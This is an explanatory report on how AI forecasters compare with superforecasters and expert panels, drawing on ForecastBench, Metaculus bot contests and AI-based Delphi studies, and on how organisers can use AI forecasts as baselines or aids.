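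Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to such comparisons even before the July result. Its earlier article, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, quotes superforecasters who warned that many questions about weather, sport and finance favour systems with quick access to data. They also noted that new AI systems enter every two weeks, so one would eventually win by luck. *Not So Fast*, the company's reply to the July result, adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally make and update forecasts in teams.

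These are good reasons not to conclude that AI has matched superforecasters at their best. They matter less for a rapid panel, whose members also answer once or twice and have little time for discussion.

A bigger concern for such an organiser is that ForecastBench shows participants the platform's forecast from ten days before their own is due. GPT-4.5's answers correlated at 0.994 with the forecasts it saw. Dominus calculated what a participant would score by repeating those forecasts. The figures below are the difficulty-adjusted results, converted to the Brier scale.

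| Forecaster, on platform questions | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| Anyone who always answers 50% | 0.25 |
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the platform's forecast | 0.235 |
| The same models, with the platform's forecast | 0.102 |
| Anyone who repeats the platform's forecast | 0.085 |
| Superforecasters, with the platform's forecast | 0.060 |
| Cassi AI's system | 0.055 |

The basic models were almost useless without the platform's forecast, and when given it, they still did worse than they would have by copying it. Of the 527 sets of forecasts that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the platforms. None was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, although the superforecasters and Cassi AI's system came closest.

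No platform is likely to have a forecast for a question that a minister's office wrote this morning. The basic models lacked access to news, so their poor result doesn't show how a system with a search tool would do on such a question. Given that result, though, an organiser shouldn't assume that any chatbot will match a superforecaster.

### Metaculus's direct contests

Metaculus runs a fairer comparison, in which professional forecasters, chosen for their track records, answer the same new questions as bots. In the spring of 2026, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it in comments, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the professionals' forecasts.

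Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question that summer (p = 0.935). For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of −0.26 means that if the professionals gave a 70% probability to the outcome that occurred, the bots gave it 69.8%.

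| Season | Bots' score | Bots' probability if the professionals gave 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer p-value implies a margin of error of roughly six points, so the bots may be somewhat better or worse than the professionals. Still, four of the ten professionals individually outscored every bot.

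Several of Good Judgment's objections don't apply to this contest, because the human forecasts were new and the professionals could exchange views. In July, Good Judgment cited the professionals' large lead in Metaculus's contests, but that lead has now almost disappeared.

The Metaculus Cup, an open tournament of about fifty questions, provides similar evidence. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 cup and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer cup on 20 August. With so few questions, luck has a large effect on the exact order.

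Using more bots doesn't necessarily help. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, equivalent to giving 62% when the professionals gave 70%. The extra bots were weaker than the top ten, and many bots run on the same few models, so their errors don't cancel out. An organiser would do better to choose a few systems with good records.

### Measuring what the panel adds

An organiser can use AI forecasts as a demanding baseline for judging a human panel. The most successful bots in Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament cost about $1.40 a question to run, so ten questions would cost about $14, much less than an hour of one expert's time. The organiser can record the AI's forecasts before the panel meets, then score the panel, the AI and the average of the two once the questions resolve.

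A panel can be less accurate than the AI and still improve the combined forecast. Suppose the AI's errors have a standard deviation of a, the panel's have a standard deviation of h, and the correlation between them is r. If neither is biased, the best weight for the panel is:

(a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

Suppose the AI's forecasts are typically off by 10 percentage points, the panel's are off by 12, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The panel should then get about 32% of the weight, and the combined forecast would typically be off by 9.3 points instead of the AI's 10. The panel should get positive weight only if the correlation is below the ratio of the AI's typical error to the panel's, which is 0.83 here. If the correlation were 0.9, averaging in the panel's forecast would make the result less accurate than the AI's forecast alone.

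The correlation between the panel's and the AI's forecasts will probably rise if experts consult a chatbot before they answer, or if the organiser shows them the AI's forecast. Each would then be a poorer check on the other. The organiser can collect private answers before showing the AI's forecast and ask the experts whether they used AI. Estimating how much weight to give each forecast takes many resolved questions, so a new panel might start with a simple average.

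Comparing a panel's forecasts with an AI's can be useful before any question resolves. If the panel gives a law a 60% chance of passing and the AI gives it 20%, the experts can read the AI's reasons after recording their own forecasts. They may know something the AI doesn't, such as a private agreement between two parties, or they may find that they overlooked how rarely such laws pass.

### Do AI models forecast better after deliberating?

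*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, 2025) tested whether AI models improve their forecasts by reading one another's. It used 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament, whose outcomes were known but came after the models' training data ended. In groups of three, each model made an independent forecast, read the group's forecasts and reasons, and then forecast again. Some groups contained GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5, while others contained three copies of one of them. The models in a group received either the same background information or different pieces of it.

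They scored each group's median forecast by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better.

| Group | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
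| Three copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Deliberation helped the mixed groups slightly, but only those whose members had the same information improved significantly. Their gain was equivalent to raising the typical probability given to the actual outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The three copies of the same model did not improve, perhaps because a model already shares most of the errors in a copy's reasoning.

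Even the significant result is fairly weak, because the researchers ran four main tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. A standard correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. Before any deliberation, the mixed groups also had lower log loss than the three copies, by about 0.02 to 0.04. Using different models may therefore help at least as much as letting them deliberate.

The experiment can't show whether AI models benefit from pooling the information each of them has. The background information, which an AI model had summarised from Metaculus comments, did not significantly improve the independent forecasts, so the models probably had little useful information to pool.

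### AI models as Delphi experts

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced every member of a Delphi panel with a language model. They told each of five copies of a model to act as a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. The copies gave estimates and reasons, another copy summarised them anonymously, and the panel then revised its answers.

The researchers tested the panel's accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI system's score, showed the panel the other systems' scores and asked it to estimate the missing one. Panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, and their estimates correlated with the real scores at 0.91 to 0.98. Guessing the average of the other systems' scores would have been off by 12 to 20 points.

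This test compared answers with hidden scores that already existed, so it did not test forecasting. It also did not test the Delphi method, because the panel answered these questions in a single round without feedback. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden system was better than all the others shown. Forecasts of AI progress nearly always require that kind of extrapolation.

For the risks the method is meant to estimate, Lorenz and Fritz could compare the AI panels only with human panels. In an earlier study by Murray's team at SaferAI, two human panels estimated how likely criminals would be to develop malware with the help of AI. Their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from one of the human panels by only 5.0 points. This shows that its answers resemble those of some experts, but not that either panel is right.

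The AI and human panels were further apart on other questions. With high warming, the human experts' median estimate was that melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by 120 millimetres by 2050, while both AI panels forecast about 65 millimetres.

Agreement within the AI panels was also misleading. In a study of ransomware, simulated specialists on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points before feedback and 0.5 after it. Different models given the same specialist role differed by 4.8 points before feedback and 4.4 after it. Varying the specialist roles therefore added little diversity, and feedback removed most of it. Comparing the first answers of different models would give an organiser a better measure of how uncertain the answer is.

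An AI panel may be most useful for testing a questionnaire. In the ransomware study, the AI panels gave strangely low estimates of how much victims paid. The question was only about victims who paid, and the instructions listed their average payment as $550,000. The instructions also listed a 30% chance of payment, and most of the simulated specialists multiplied the two, which gives $165,000. After the researchers clarified the wording, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates were within 6% of the human median. With an AI panel, an organiser could find such an ambiguity in minutes, before any expert sees the question.

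*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) came closer to a real forecasting test. It compared an AI Delphi panel with Metaculus forecasts and sorted the AI's predictions into correct and incorrect ones. The AI panel's probabilities were less extreme than those from Metaculus. The study gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers changed little between rounds, so one whose answers varied by 2 percentage points would count five times as much as one whose answers varied by 10. This weighting could reward a model for ignoring good arguments.

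### AI support for human panels

Organisers can also keep human experts and use AI to prepare and summarise the evidence. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tried this at Google Research with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first tested whether the model could reproduce the conclusions of six published sources of medical consensus, using only public evidence that predated each source. It matched 95% of the conclusions, but they may have been in its training data, and instructions to use only older sources can't remove their influence.

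Next, Gemini and six clinicians answered the same 20 questions about insomnia, and their answers pointed in the same direction on 95% of the questions. Finally, two panels of six senior experts used the method to write advice on fitness training and reached consensus on more than 90% of the items. The researchers counted some differing ratings as "conditional" consensus if a single facilitator decided that the experts' reasons could be reconciled.

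None of these tests compared the advice with what happened to patients or athletes. They suggest that AI can save experts time reviewing evidence, but not that it makes their judgements more accurate.

A Real-Time AI Delphi adds an AI model to the roundless format. The model could summarise the experts' reasons as they arrive, which might spare someone who joins late from reading thirty comments. But every expert would then depend on the same summary, which could mislead the whole panel. Organisers could reduce this risk by letting experts read the original comments too. No published study appears to have tested this format against outcomes.

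### Questions that remain difficult for AI

Good results on ordinary forecasts may not carry over to conditional ones, such as the chance of an accident if a licensing law passes. Alexander spoke to staff at the Forecasting Research Institute and reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. These staff expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test.

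AI could make it more practical to separate a law's effects from the circumstances in which it passes. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether an incident has occurred, create 1,024 combinations, and an AI system could forecast all of them while a human panel could not. The result would still be wrong if the list left out an important factor or the AI misjudged many of the combinations.

The institute is testing this ability with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which nobody can do with a real law. However, a game has fixed rules, and companies may respond to a law in ways nobody has tried before.

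The evidence is also weak on novel events. On half of ForecastBench's platform questions, the platform's forecast was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the outcome already seemed nearly certain. Good Judgment also describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions about as well as the market, partly by relying on market data. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters gave it a 100% chance, the market a little over 90%, and the AI at one point slightly less than 90%. An AI that follows a market can't correct the market's mistakes, although the difference in Brier score between the superforecasters and the AI on that one decision is only about 0.01.

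AI models have also made good and bad forecasts about their own field. Metaculus asked whether bots would reach a high place in one of its forecasting cups. The professionals put the chance at 0.7%, largely because two leading bots were then ranked 277th and 299th. The bots put it at 81%, and it happened. But they had not found their current rankings and were relying on a general assumption that AI was improving, so they may have done better partly because they lacked that information.

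That question alone would earn the bots about 475 points, an average of nearly five points per question in a 100-question contest. One surprise about AI can therefore outweigh small differences on all the other questions.

Some AI forecasts about AI can't be scored because they are qualitative. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), for example, used a panel of language models to describe how generative AI might develop.

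AI forecasters can also share people's errors about AI, because they learn from what people have written. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, not long before OpenAI's agents solved one. An organiser who compared the two forecasts would have seen that they agreed, and might have trusted both more.
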